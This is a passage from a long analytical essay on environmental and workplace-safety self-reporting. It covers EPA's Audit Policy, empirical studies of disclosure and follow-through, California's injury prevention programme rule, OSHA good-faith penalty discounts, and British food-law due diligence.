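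Suppose employees commit 20 violations a year, and the regulator discovers 10% of them and fines the company 100,000 for each. The company expects to pay 200,000 a year. Regular audits would cut the violations to 15 but create records that double the regulator's chance of discovering each one. Expected fines would rise to 300,000, so the company would be better off not auditing, even if audits were free. Doubling the fine would give the company even more reason not to audit, because audits would then add 200,000 to its expected fines instead of 100,000. Waiving fines for violations that an audit uncovers removes this reason not to audit.

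Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) argument for reduced fines, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, applies even to offenders who know exactly what they did. If the chance of getting caught is 10% and the fine is 100,000, staying silent costs 10,000 on average. A regulator that charges 9,900 to anyone who confesses gives every violator a reason to confess, and breaking the rule remains almost as expensive as before.

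Self-reporting also reduces the number of inspections a regulator needs to make. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the regulator inspects a random 10% of firms, or 100 a year. If all 200 violators report themselves, the regulator can inspect 10% of the other 800 with 80 visits. It has to keep making those visits even though inspectors will find no violations, because violators would otherwise stop reporting themselves.

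In this model, the discount is just large enough to make reporting a violation worthwhile. EPA's full waiver is more generous, and a company that counted on it might break the rules deliberately and report the violation later. EPA can limit this by taking back the economic benefit of the violation, so that the company gains nothing by complying late. It also refuses relief to repeat violators, whom it normally punishes more heavily.

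### Which violations are worth reporting

Keeping the economic benefit in the fine also makes some violations too expensive to report. For example, a company might file a form late and also fail to maintain a scrubber. Filing late saved it 1,000 and would bring a gravity penalty of 30,000. Neglecting the scrubber saved 40,000 and would bring a gravity penalty of 60,000. The regulator has a 10% chance of discovering each violation.

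| | Late form | Neglected scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine if the company stays silent | 3,100 | 10,000 |
| Fine if it reports and gets the full waiver | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Fine if it reports and gets the 75% reduction | 8,500 | 55,000 |

Reporting pays only for the late form, and only with the full waiver. If p is the chance of discovery, B the economic benefit and G the gravity penalty, a company that can get the full waiver gains by reporting when

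B < p × (B + G).

A fine can combine the company's gain from the violation (B) with a punitive amount (G). If reporting removes all of G but none of B, and the chance of discovery is 10%, reporting lowers the expected fine only when B is less than a ninth of G. If reporting removes only 75% of G, the company is certain to pay the remaining quarter, so reporting can't lower the expected fine unless the chance of discovery is above 25%.

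These calculations leave out the cost of fixing the violation, which discourages reporting, and relief from prosecution, which encourages it. EPA may also choose not to collect the economic benefit, in which case a company that gets the full waiver pays no fine. Still, the calculations suggest that companies will mostly report paperwork violations.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared cases under the Audit Policy with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting than emissions. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of the policy's effect on pollution if most of them concern reporting violations, although EPA had cited the policy's record as a success.

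This pattern could arise even if companies aren't hiding serious violations. EPA's conditions exclude many emissions violations, because readings from legally required monitors don't count as voluntary discoveries and violations that caused serious harm are ineligible. Some companies may fix serious problems without telling anyone, which is good for safety. Others may audit only their paperwork because it is cheap to check, or report small violations to look cooperative. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing reported violations with detected ones.

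EPA's online reporting system, launched in December 2015, gives paperwork violations a further advantage. If a company certifies that it has met all the conditions, the system automatically confirms that the company owes no civil penalty, according to EPA. Only violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell officials and the public about the hazardous chemicals they hold, can qualify. Failures to report a chemical release don't qualify, and neither do violations that brought the company a significant economic benefit.

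A company that reports an emissions violation gets only a letter acknowledging receipt. EPA decides whether the company qualifies for a reduced fine only if it considers enforcement action, so the company reports without knowing what it will pay. By 2018, over half of the roughly 545 disclosures a year through the system concerned the right-to-know law, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018).

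Those disclosures can still matter for safety, since firefighters need to know which chemicals are in a burning building, but filing the form doesn't make the chemicals less likely to catch fire.

Automatic treatment also requires EPA to trust companies' certificates. EPA spot-checks the disclosures the system resolves and screens the others for signs of crimes or imminent hazards. In June 2022, EPA's inspector general concluded that the agency couldn't be sure its screening was effective, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Agency Watchdog* reports.

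### Whether enforcement pressure leads to disclosure

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, companies confess because they fear getting caught. Short and Toffel (2008) tested this in *Coerced Confessions*, using data on plants that had and hadn't disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. Plants were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them.

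Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, found no such effect. His result probably differs from Short and Toffel's partly because he compared companies that had disclosed violations with companies whose violations EPA had discovered, while their sample also included plants with no known violation.

Comparing disclosers only with violators caught by EPA makes the effect of inspections hard to see. Suppose inspections frighten companies into disclosing, so that 60% of disclosers have had a recent inspection, compared with 30% of all companies. The share among caught violators might also be 60% or higher, because inspections are one of the main ways EPA catches them. The two groups could then look alike even though inspections had led companies to disclose.

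Stretesky's design has the advantage that every company in it had something to disclose. Regulators tend to inspect plants they suspect, and those plants have more violations to report, so Short and Toffel's result could partly reflect those violations rather than fear of inspectors. On balance, Short and Toffel's comparison fits the question better, because a company deciding whether to audit itself usually doesn't know whether it has broken a rule.

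Short and Toffel also found that plants disclosed more where they had immunity for the violations they reported. Many states passed immunity or audit privilege laws in the 1990s. Immunity laws waive penalties for violations that a company finds and discloses. Audit privilege laws prevent regulators or courts from using a company's audit report as evidence.

The Texas Audit Act of 1995 grants immunity from civil and administrative penalties under the state's environmental, health and safety rules. According to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*, supporters credit the law with uncovering and fixing problems that might otherwise have gone undetected, while critics call it a get-out-of-jail-free card.

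Privilege is harder to justify than immunity. Both respond to Arlen's problem, but a company must report a violation to the regulator to get immunity, whereas privilege can keep the regulator from learning what the company knew. What the company knew is often the best evidence of whether it was careful. Many privilege laws reduce this danger by withdrawing protection from companies that don't promptly fix what they find. EPA opposed audit privileges when it issued its own policy.

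### Cleaner records after disclosure

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, ask whether regulators can learn anything about a plant's future conduct from its disclosure of a violation. They treat disclosure as a signal, an action a firm takes to try to show that it is careful when others can't observe this directly. A signal works only if careless firms have too much to lose by copying it.

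If a reputation for good compliance is worth 50,000 to a plant because inspectors will visit less often, and disclosing costs a careful plant 20,000 and a careless one 80,000, only the careful plant will disclose. Regulators can then treat disclosure as evidence of care. If disclosing costs each plant 5,000, both will do it and regulators learn nothing about which is careful. Toffel and Short argue that many voluntary environmental programmes have this problem. They cite a review of earlier studies in which participants improved their environmental performance no more than non-participants. Disclosing a violation under the Audit Policy costs more than signing a code of conduct, so it should be a better signal.

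On average, plants that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also began to scrutinise them less. When Toffel and Short divided the plants by past compliance, they found strong evidence of both changes at plants with clean records and none at plants with poor ones. In a version published in 2011, they put more weight on the overall improvement.

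Toxic releases are a better measure of a plant's environmental performance than recorded violations, because inspectors who visit less often record fewer violations even if the plant hasn't changed. But plants report much of the American data on releases themselves, so a plant that started underreporting would also look cleaner. A plant seems unlikely to start underreporting just after volunteering a violation, though some might disclose one to gain regulators' trust.

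The lack of evidence that plants with poor records improved is not strong evidence of no effect, because few of these plants may have disclosed violations and a real improvement could have gone undetected.

### Who follows through on a promise to self-police

A company that uses the Audit Policy also promises to prevent the same violation from happening again. It can keep that promise on paper by writing a new procedure and appointing a compliance manager, without changing how the plant runs. Organisational researchers call this form of paper compliance symbolic adoption.

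In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such promises lead to real changes. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, and judged follow-through by the plants' later compliance practices and results. Follow-through depended on how closely regulators watched the plant and its competitors, whether the plant had promised under an explicit threat, and the plant's past record.

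Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators monitored them and their competitors heavily. The finding fits deterrence theory but goes against the hope that self-policing can replace inspectors. It is more convincing because the closely watched plants looked better even though more inspections usually find more violations.

Monitoring a plant's competitors could help it keep its promise in two ways. Running pollution controls all year puts the plant at a cost disadvantage to rivals that switch theirs off, and this disadvantage shrinks if inspectors make the rivals comply too. Managers may also learn from inspections elsewhere how seriously the regulator takes the rules, as managers of pulp and paper mills seemed to in Shimshack and Ward's study.

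If surveillance makes plants keep their promises, rewarding those promises with fewer inspections may make plants less likely to keep them. Yet Kaplow and Shavell's argument depends on saving inspections, and Toffel and Short found that regulators did reduce their scrutiny of disclosers with clean records. The reduction was apparently not large enough to stop these plants from improving on average, but a regulator that stopped inspecting disclosers altogether couldn't rely on that result.

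Plants that were explicitly threatened when they committed to self-policing, however, were less likely to follow through than plants that committed without a threat. EPA has made such threats in campaigns aimed at particular industries, inviting companies to audit themselves and warning that it might inspect those that didn't.

Short and Toffel explain this by managers' motives. Managers who volunteer to police their own companies may see it as something a responsible company does, and so continue when nobody is checking. Those who promise to do it because of a threat may feel that promising was enough to satisfy the regulator. General surveillance doesn't seem to have this effect, perhaps because it applies to everyone and doesn't make a particular promise a way to avoid punishment.

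But threats also change which companies promise to police themselves. Suppose that without a threat, 10 out of 100 companies promise, all of them keen, and 8 follow through. With a threat, another 40 companies promise reluctantly, and 12 of those follow through. The share that keeps its promise falls from 80% to 40%, even though the threat hasn't made any company less willing and the number that police themselves has risen from 8 to 20. The finding is therefore a reason for regulators to trust a promise less if they extracted it with a threat, but it doesn't establish that they should avoid threats.

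Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely than others to follow through. This is a stronger result than that of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, which found no evidence that such plants improved. Some of these plants may lack the staff or equipment to police themselves, and others may have disclosed only to get the reduced fine. The policy seems to have the least effect at the plants where better compliance would be most valuable.

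EPA's ban on repeat violations only partly deals with this, because it covers only the same or closely related violations. A plant with a long record of breaking air rules can still get full relief for a waste violation. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement based on deterrence. Their evidence supports using it mainly as an addition to inspections at plants with good records.

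### Hazardous waste plants and Michigan factories

Stafford (2007) looked at hazardous waste rules in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* Frequently inspected plants were more likely to disclose violations, which agrees with *Coerced Confessions*. Plants that disclosed were then less likely to be inspected, and the reduction was larger for plants with poor records than for those with good ones.

Toffel and Short found the reverse for air pollution, where only plants with clean records got a significant reduction in inspections. Both results may be right, because the two studies cover different laws, often enforced by different offices. Plants with poor records also start with more inspections, which leaves more room for a reduction.

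Stafford's result is more worrying for safety, because a plant with a bad record could report a minor violation, pay little or nothing, and receive fewer visits from inspectors who might have found something worse. Stafford warned that plants may be able to disclose strategically to reduce inspections. The study doesn't show that they do, since a plant might also disclose because it has started to take the rules seriously, in which case it would deserve fewer visits.

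A company can audit itself without disclosing anything to EPA, so disclosures give only a partial picture of self-policing. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied the audits themselves, at manufacturing plants in Michigan, in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* Larger plants and those under stricter regulation were more likely to audit, and plants with poor compliance records were less likely to.

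They found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules. This seems to conflict with Toffel and Short's finding, but an audit only identifies a company's violations, while disclosure under the Audit Policy requires the company to correct them and take steps to prevent more. The difference may also come from the outcome each study measured, or from how it accounted for plants choosing whether to audit.

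### Plants that choose to take part

Plants choose whether to disclose, which limits all the studies of what disclosure achieves. Suppose half of the plants that disclose have just hired a manager who is determined to clean up. The manager orders an audit, reports what it finds, and cuts toxic releases by 40%, a cut the manager would have made without the Audit Policy. Releases at disclosing plants then fall by 20% on average, even if the policy did nothing. Comparing them with plants of the same size, industry and past record doesn't solve the problem, because the data don't show which plants have a new manager.

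A plant that audits itself after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway, so timing can also make self-audits look more effective than they are. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing trends before the disclosure, but a sudden accident or a change of owner may not be preceded by any trend.

Comparing disclosers with other plants also misses the policy's effects on companies that never disclose. Some may audit more because they know that reporting a violation would reduce the fine, and then fix what they find without reporting it. Others may take less care because they know they could get a reduced fine. EPA introduced the policy nationwide at once, so no states were left without it for comparison. State immunity laws started at different times, but the states that passed them may also have been changing their enforcement in other ways.

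EPA could learn more by inviting a random half of eligible plants to audit themselves. Researchers would compare pollution at all the invited plants, including those that declined, with pollution at the uninvited plants. The Gujarat experiments show that a regulator can run such a test. If few invited plants took part, however, the test would need very many plants to detect an effect.

### Self-disclosure under "compliance first"

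EPA received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, covering violations at 957 facilities. According to EPA, the yearly number has stayed between 527 and 665 since fiscal 2016, although the agency warned in *Identified Limitations with Analyzing and Interpreting Annual Results Data and Charts* that its methods of reporting disclosures had changed. EPA carried out about 15 inspections for each disclosure in fiscal 2025, so self-reporting supplements inspections but is far from replacing them.

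In a December 2025 memo, EPA told its enforcement staff to put compliance first and resolve violations quickly through outreach, training, technical help and incentives for voluntary audits and self-disclosure, according to Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (2025) reports that some environmental advocates expect more illegal pollution if companies stop believing that EPA will pursue them, while lawyers think the effect depends on how staff apply the memo.

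A group of state attorneys general also criticised the memo. In a reply dated July 24, 2026, EPA (2026) wrote that it still supported its existing policies on voluntary audits and self-correction, but was reviewing the use of third-party audits and verification as terms imposed on violators in enforcement cases. EPA argued that these requirements had gone beyond what the law clearly allows. If it stops using them, it will rely more on voluntary self-policing, which Short and Toffel found least dependable at plants with poor records.

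Smaller penalties also make the Audit Policy's discount less valuable. Of the cases that EPA began and settled in the first year of the second Trump administration, 71% ended without a fine. If the company with the late form had the same chance of escaping a fine after EPA caught it, staying silent would cost it about 900 on average instead of 3,100. Reporting would cost 1,000, so even a paperwork violation would no longer be worth disclosing. The 2025 figures can't show whether companies have drawn this conclusion, because that fiscal year ended before EPA issued the memo.

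## Written safety programmes in California and penalty discounts for good faith

EPA lets companies decide whether to look for their own violations, but California has required every employer since July 1991 to "establish, implement and maintain an effective Injury and Illness Prevention Program", a duty set out in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*. Federal OSHA has no such general rule, but it reduces fines for employers with a safety programme. An employer can also avoid a citation by proving that it enforced its safety rules and a worker broke them anyway.

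### How inspectors checked California's rule

The rule's general clause requires an effective written programme, and its specific clauses set out what the programme must do. Employers must, among other things, survey the workplace for hazards, correct the ones they find, investigate injuries and train workers. *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a guide on San Francisco's city website, lists eight required elements, the last being record-keeping.

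An inspector can check for a document in a minute, but has to question workers to find out whether the employer really trains them.

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, studied the rule for RAND, an American research institute. Cal/OSHA inspectors had to check compliance with the rule in almost every inspection, and they cited violations of it in about a quarter of inspections. But 80% of those citations were only for lacking a written programme, and inspectors cited the rule's specific clauses in about 5% of inspections.

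Senior Cal/OSHA officials told the researchers that inspectors often only asked whether the employer had a written safety programme. A firm with an unused template could therefore pass, even if it had never trained anyone. For the same reason, nobody knows how many of the firms without a written programme had also neglected the specific duties.

The fines were small, averaging $125 per violation according to the headline of *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012), a report on the study in the trade magazine ISHN.

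Firms that inspectors had cited once under the rule were much less likely to break it again, an effect known as specific deterrence. There was little visible general deterrence, as other firms seem to have learned little from these citations. Violations became less common in the first two years, then stayed fairly constant, and Mendeloff and colleagues concluded that newly inspected workplaces were no more likely to have a written programme two decades after the rule began. The weak general deterrence is unsurprising when a firm without a written programme faces a small chance of a $125 fine.

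### Injuries before and after a citation

The researchers used three sources of data on injuries:

| Source | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA Data Initiative | Yearly rate of all recorded injuries and illnesses | Mostly workplaces with at least 40 employees, which report their own figures |
| California's workers' compensation information system | Number of injury reports sent to the state | Many missing reports, because there was no penalty for failing to send them |
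| Insurance rating bureau | How far a firm's past claims raise or lower its insurance premium | Only firms with a single site, and slow to change because it averages three years of claims |

The study covered inspections up to 2006 in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, according to Medical Xpress (2012). It left out construction and agriculture, which are among the most dangerous industries.

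The researchers first tested whether firms that violated the rule had worse safety records before the inspection. Firms that had failed to train workers or investigate accidents did. Firms that lacked only the document had better records than firms with no violation of the rule, so a missing document was a poor sign of danger. Inspectors mostly found missing documents at small workplaces on a first visit, and an owner who works alongside a few employees may be able to keep them safe without writing anything down.

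The second test compared injuries before and after the inspection. In the OSHA data, the rate of recorded injuries fell by more than 20% over the two years after inspectors cited a specific clause, but did not improve after they cited only the missing document. The obvious explanation is that an employer cited for not training workers has to train them, while an employer cited for having no document only has to write one.

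This is good evidence against relying on the document, but weaker evidence for the size of the benefit. The state's compensation data showed no clear effect, perhaps because so many reports were missing. Many inspections also follow accidents, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever inspectors do. The researchers partly addressed this by separately examining inspections not triggered by accidents, and found that injuries fell after those too.

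The researchers could not randomly assign citations, though. An inspector who asks about training probably also spends longer looking at the machines. Some of the fall in injuries may therefore come from hazards that a thorough inspector made the employer fix, rather than from a better safety programme. Studies of OSHA inspections with penalties also struggle to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the hazards that led to it.

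Medical Xpress reports that the researchers found no evidence of a fall in California's workplace death rate after the rule took effect. This is weak evidence on whether a properly run programme prevents injuries. Cal/OSHA was inspecting roughly 9,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year. If inspectors cited the specific clauses in 5% of those visits, the citations reached about 450 workplaces, or one in 1,500. Even a large improvement at those workplaces would be too small to detect in statewide figures. But a rule that covers every employer should also have changed behaviour at workplaces that inspectors never visited, and the study found no sign that it did.

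Preventing a work injury is worth about $15,000 to $50,000, according to most estimates cited by Medical Xpress. At a workplace with 100 workers and five recorded injuries a year, a 20% reduction would prevent one injury, a benefit worth more than a hundred times the average fine. But part of that benefit goes to the worker and the insurer, so the employer may still find it cheaper to buy a template.

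### What good faith takes off an OSHA fine

OSHA's good-faith discount looks better designed than the way inspectors enforced California's general clause. To get the full 25%, an employer needs a safety system that covers leadership, worker participation, finding and controlling hazards, training, and programme evaluation. According to OSHA, an employer whose documented system has only incidental deficiencies gets 15%, and one whose system has major deficiencies gets no discount. In exceptional cases, an employer with up to 25 workers can get the full discount for an effective but unwritten system.

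An inspector still has to judge whether the system is effective, often after finding a violation that it failed to prevent. Good faith is also only one of several grounds for a discount. OSHA applies reductions for the employer's size, good faith and history one after another, so each later percentage applies to an already reduced penalty.

Gilmore (2026) explains in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* that in July 2025 OSHA raised the penalty reduction for employers with 11 to 25 workers from 60% to 70%, and the reduction for a good history from 10% to 20%. The good-faith percentages stayed the same. The table shows the effect on the penalty for a serious violation of moderate gravity, for employers that qualify for the full good-faith and history reductions.

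| | 20 workers, before the change | 20 workers, after the change | 300 workers, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fine | $14,187 | $14,187 | $14,187 |
| After the size reduction | $5,675 | $4,256 | $14,187 |
| After 25% for good faith | $4,256 | $3,192 | $10,640 |
| After the history reduction | $3,830 | $2,554 | $8,512 |

The change cut both the smaller employer's fine and the saving from its safety programme by a third. Without the good-faith discount, the employer would now pay $3,405, so the programme saves it about $850, down from nearly $1,280.

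An employer gets even that saving only if an inspector visits and finds a violation. At the federal average of one visit every 191 years, an $850 discount is worth about $4 a year for each violation. With a 10% chance of a visit each year, it is worth $85. Either amount is too little to persuade an employer to write a safety programme, let alone run one. Most employers that collect the discount presumably have a programme for some other reason, such as insurance, lawsuits or a customer's demands, so the discount probably has little effect, good or bad.

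The U.S. Department of Labor defended the 2025 changes by arguing that small employers working in good faith should not face the same penalties as large ones with abundant resources. But the larger reductions don't depend on evidence of good faith. A careless employer with 20 workers normally gets 70% off for its size. An employer that no inspector has ever visited can get another 20% off for its history, almost as much as it would get for a complete safety system, although the lack of a visit is very little evidence of how safe it is.

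OSHA also takes 15% off the penalty for a "quick fix", which rewards physical changes more directly. The employer must correct the hazard permanently, for instance by fitting a guard to a machine, and not just move the worker away from the hazard. The inspector must see simple repairs on site. For other repairs, the employer normally has five days and must send proof such as photographs. The discount doesn't cover the most serious violations or those linked to serious injuries. It rewards real safety investment after an inspection, but gives employers no reason to fix hazards beforehand.

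OSHA did not raise its fines for inflation in 2026. The law ties the increase to the consumer price index for October 2025, and a government shutdown prevented officials from producing that figure. The maximum for a serious violation therefore remains $16,550. The minimum is now $1,085, which is the lowest starting fine of $7,093 after all four discounts. Together the discounts can reduce a fine by up to 85%, but good faith accounts for only a small part of that.

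### When the employer blames the worker

Good faith matters much more in the defence of unpreventable employee misconduct, because a successful defence cancels the citation. The employer must prove that it had a rule that would have prevented the violation, communicated the rule to workers, took reasonable steps to find out whether they followed it, and enforced it when they didn't.

OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations, applied this test in 2020 to Blakeley Boatworks, an Alabama shipyard with about 35 employees. A supervisor and another worker were replacing part of a ladder inside a barge tank without fall protection. The supervisor fell more than eight feet and went to hospital with serious injuries. A colleague had cut the materials for a scaffold and put them beside the tank, but the two men hadn't built it.

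Blakeley's paperwork was good. The company required fall protection from four feet, while OSHA's standard required it only above five. It also had a written policy of increasingly severe discipline for workers who broke the rules. The judge who first heard the case accepted the defence and cancelled the citation. He believed the company's explanation that it had no earlier records of discipline because there had been no violations to punish.

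OSHRC reversed the decision and upheld the citation and a fine of $4,900. Blakeley had produced ten disciplinary records from that year, but nine dated from after the accident and the other was for carelessly burning a mat. The company's policy required it to record reprimands, but it hadn't recorded the second worker's, and it promoted him less than three weeks after the accident. Eight months later, it still hadn't disciplined the supervisor.

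This resembles the discerning court in the earlier example, which rejects most files with no real precautions behind them. A written rule did not help Blakeley without evidence that managers had used it. Washington State's *DOSH Directive 5.10* quotes a state law that similarly requires employers to enforce their programmes "in practice and not just in theory".

OSHRC looks for evidence of enforcement mainly in documents. An employer that relies only on oral reprimands will rarely succeed unless it has a long and almost clean safety record. A foreman who corrects people on the spot every day may do more for safety than one who fills in a disciplinary form every month, yet the forms are better evidence. The law firm Schwabe notes that employers can often prove they had rules and communicated them, but lack records of checking and enforcing them.

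The commission doesn't always require documents. In a July 2020 case about an excavation contractor, it accepted training that the company hadn't documented, according to the law firm Seyfarth. It still rejected the defence, upheld a wilful violation and imposed a $35,000 penalty.

The defence means that a company can benefit from recording its own failures. Schwabe advises that inspectors may find an audit more credible if it identified violations that the employer then corrected than if it identified none. In Arlen's model, a company avoids audits because they create evidence against it, but here the same evidence can help the company if it acted on what it found.

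The defence also steers firms towards disciplining workers. If Blakeley had sent someone to put up the scaffold before the two men entered the tank, they would have had less chance to forget or ignore the rule. That would have been a better precaution than a reprimand, but only a history of reprimands would have helped the company prove the part of the defence it lost on.

### Programmes that employers choose to join

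Some governments reward employers for safety programmes even if they have no violations. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given a 5% discount on workers' compensation premiums to firms with a certified safety committee of managers and workers. A firm that pays $25,000 a year in premiums saves $1,250 a year, far more than the expected value of OSHA's penalty discount.

Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, compared participating firms with others that had been about equally likely to join, and found that injury rates fell no faster at the participating firms. In a sample of participants whose compliance had been audited, injury rates fell more at firms that followed the programme's requirements well than at those that followed them badly.

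Liu and colleagues conclude that the programme probably prevents injuries when firms carry it out, but that too few did. If 30% of participants complied well and cut their injuries by 10%, for example, the average reduction would be only 3%, which could easily go undetected. However, the firms that complied well may have had managers who would have improved safety without a committee. The comparison between all participants and other firms is less affected by this problem, and it showed no benefit.

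A 2026 study of Ontario's programme for safety management systems similarly found that enrolling had little effect, while completing action plans had a larger one. Firms choose both whether to enrol and whether to finish a plan, so determined managers may explain part of this result too.

Certification to OHSAS 18001 has a better record. This international standard set requirements for how companies managed safety, and private auditors certified firms that met them. ISO 45001 has since replaced it. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel found that American workplaces that obtained certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries fell by about another 20% relative to similar workplaces.

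Johnson and Toffel also worked on the OSHA lottery study, but the workplaces in this study had chosen to take part, and the injury figures come from employers' own records. Still, the result suggests that certificates are not always empty. Companies that sought OHSAS 18001 certification volunteered to have auditors examine how they ran their systems and return to check them again, whereas many California inspectors only asked to see a document.

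A regulator that rewards a safety programme with fewer inspections gives up one way of checking it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Michigan Program Recognizes Smaller Employers for Effective Safety Systems* (2026) describes a scheme that lets approved workplaces go up to three years without a programmed inspection. The state can then send its inspectors to more dangerous places at little risk if approval depends on a close look at the workplace, but if approval depends mostly on documents, Michigan could be exempting workplaces that inspectors ought to visit.

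### Why firms build programmes for show

Sociologists and legal scholars have tried to explain why firms create programmes that change little, and why courts reward them. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman (1992) studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but didn't spell out what employers had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. These signalled to outsiders that the employer took the law seriously, but managers could often go on hiring and promoting people as before.

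According to Edelman, such structures can change what the law means in practice. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend them, other employers copy them, and judges come to see them as signs of a responsible employer. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures without asking whether they worked.

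In the Blakeley case, the company nearly kept credit it had received just for having a disciplinary policy. The first judge gave it that credit, and only the commission asked whether anyone had used the policy. California's requirement of an "effective" programme is also vague enough to encourage firms to focus on paperwork, because a firm can be sure it has a written programme but can't easily tell how much training would make it effective.

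In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, law professor Krawiec (2003) criticises American law for often reducing a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme, although there was little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct. Krawiec argues that this leads to too little deterrence and a growing number of expensive programmes that may not work. Lawyers, consultants and compliance officers earn money from these programmes, which gives them a reason to support the liability reductions.

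This theory explains California's missing-document citations well, but it has limits. Edelman recognised that a programme set up for show may still acquire staff who believe in it and push for real changes. The improvement after OHSAS 18001 certification may be an example. Weak evidence that programmes work is a reason to test them before rewarding companies for them, not proof that they all fail.

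### Paperwork and the safety of the work itself

Useless paperwork can also make work more dangerous by using up time. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, which is what organisations do in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is whether people are safe while they work. Safety work includes meetings, audits, forms and training. Some of it removes hazards, but some mainly shows managers, customers or regulators that the organisation cares about safety. This second kind can continue for years without preventing any injuries because it satisfies those people.

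A supervisor who spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on forms has less time to watch the work, which makes the workplace less safe if the forms only repeat what everyone already knows.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) go further in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, arguing that completing a plan can lead managers to think they have dealt with a hazard when they have only described it. They may then stop looking for a way to remove it. Food businesses face the same danger with HACCP plans that staff don't follow.

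These arguments describe how paperwork could cause harm and fit many accounts of accidents, but they don't measure how often it does. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to produce more or fewer safety documents and then counted the injuries. Accident investigators also tend to find unused plans because they rarely examine plants where nothing went wrong.

Documents can also prevent accidents, especially where people who depend on one another never meet. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, day workers removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) found serious failings in the permit system, through which the night shift should have learned about the work. Permits might have prevented the deaths if they had been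 used well.

Written accounts of injuries and near misses also let a company learn from events that no current employee remembers. Someone planning a repair can look up what went wrong last time, and will learn more from an honest record of failures than from a tidy file.

Surgical checklists are an example of a useful document whose effects have been measured. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. After Ontario required its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths at 101 hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that was not statistically significant. The first study may have overstated the benefit because it had no control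 group, but its teams may also have used the checklist more carefully than teams that were required to adopt it.

Inspectors can check a company's safety documents against the hazards they find, even though they can't watch how the company uses those documents all year. Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that an inspector who finds an unguarded machine should ask the manager how the company's safety programme allowed it, much as British inspectors do with employers' risk assessments. The manager might show that a survey had identified the problem and a guard was on order, or admit that nobody had done a survey. These conversations would lengthen each visit, so Cal/OSHA would make fewer visits with the same staff.

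## Britain's due diligence defence in food law and the 2005 E. coli outbreak in South Wales

OSHA takes at most 25% off a fine when an employer has a good safety programme. Under British food law, a business with a good enough system can escape conviction altogether. Prosecutors under the *Food Safety Act 1990* only have to prove that the food didn't meet the legal requirements, not that the business meant to sell bad food or was careless. The business can then raise the due diligence defence in section 21, which it has to prove on the balance of probabilities.

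The defence can spare a business heavy penalties. In England and Wales, the Crown Court can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, according to *The Food Safety Act 1990* (2009), a guide for businesses from the Food Standards Agency, the national food regulator. The same defence applies to selling unsafe food, which has been an offence under separate regulations since 2004, and to breaches of the food hygiene regulations.

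### What courts have accepted

Two cases about similar defences in other consumer laws show what courts look for. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced-price packs ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones and the shop manager didn't notice. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, acquitted Tesco. The company had a system for instructing and supervising its shops, and the magistrates had found that it took care to make the system work. The judges treated the manager as a different person from the company, so they did not attribute his lapse to Tesco.

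The due diligence defence is most useful to large firms, because a supermarket's head office can show that it trained and supervised the manager who made the mistake. In a small butcher's shop, the owner may both write the rules and break them.

Boots, a chain of chemists, failed with the due diligence defence in *Garrett v Boots Chemists* (1980) after selling pencils that contained more lead than the law allowed. It had told its suppliers about the limit and made them promise to meet it, but it hadn't tested any pencils. The court decided that a company of its size should at least have tested random samples, although a village shop might not have to. British courts, like OSHRC in the Blakeley case, want evidence that a company put its system into practice.

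A business can sometimes rely on somebody else's check. In *Carrick District Council v Taunton Vale Meat Traders* (1994), a meat company accused of selling unfit beef successfully relied on an official meat inspector's approval of it. Such reliance is reasonable when an inspector has examined the meat itself, but much less so when an inspector has only walked round the premises months earlier.

### Why supermarkets began to audit their suppliers

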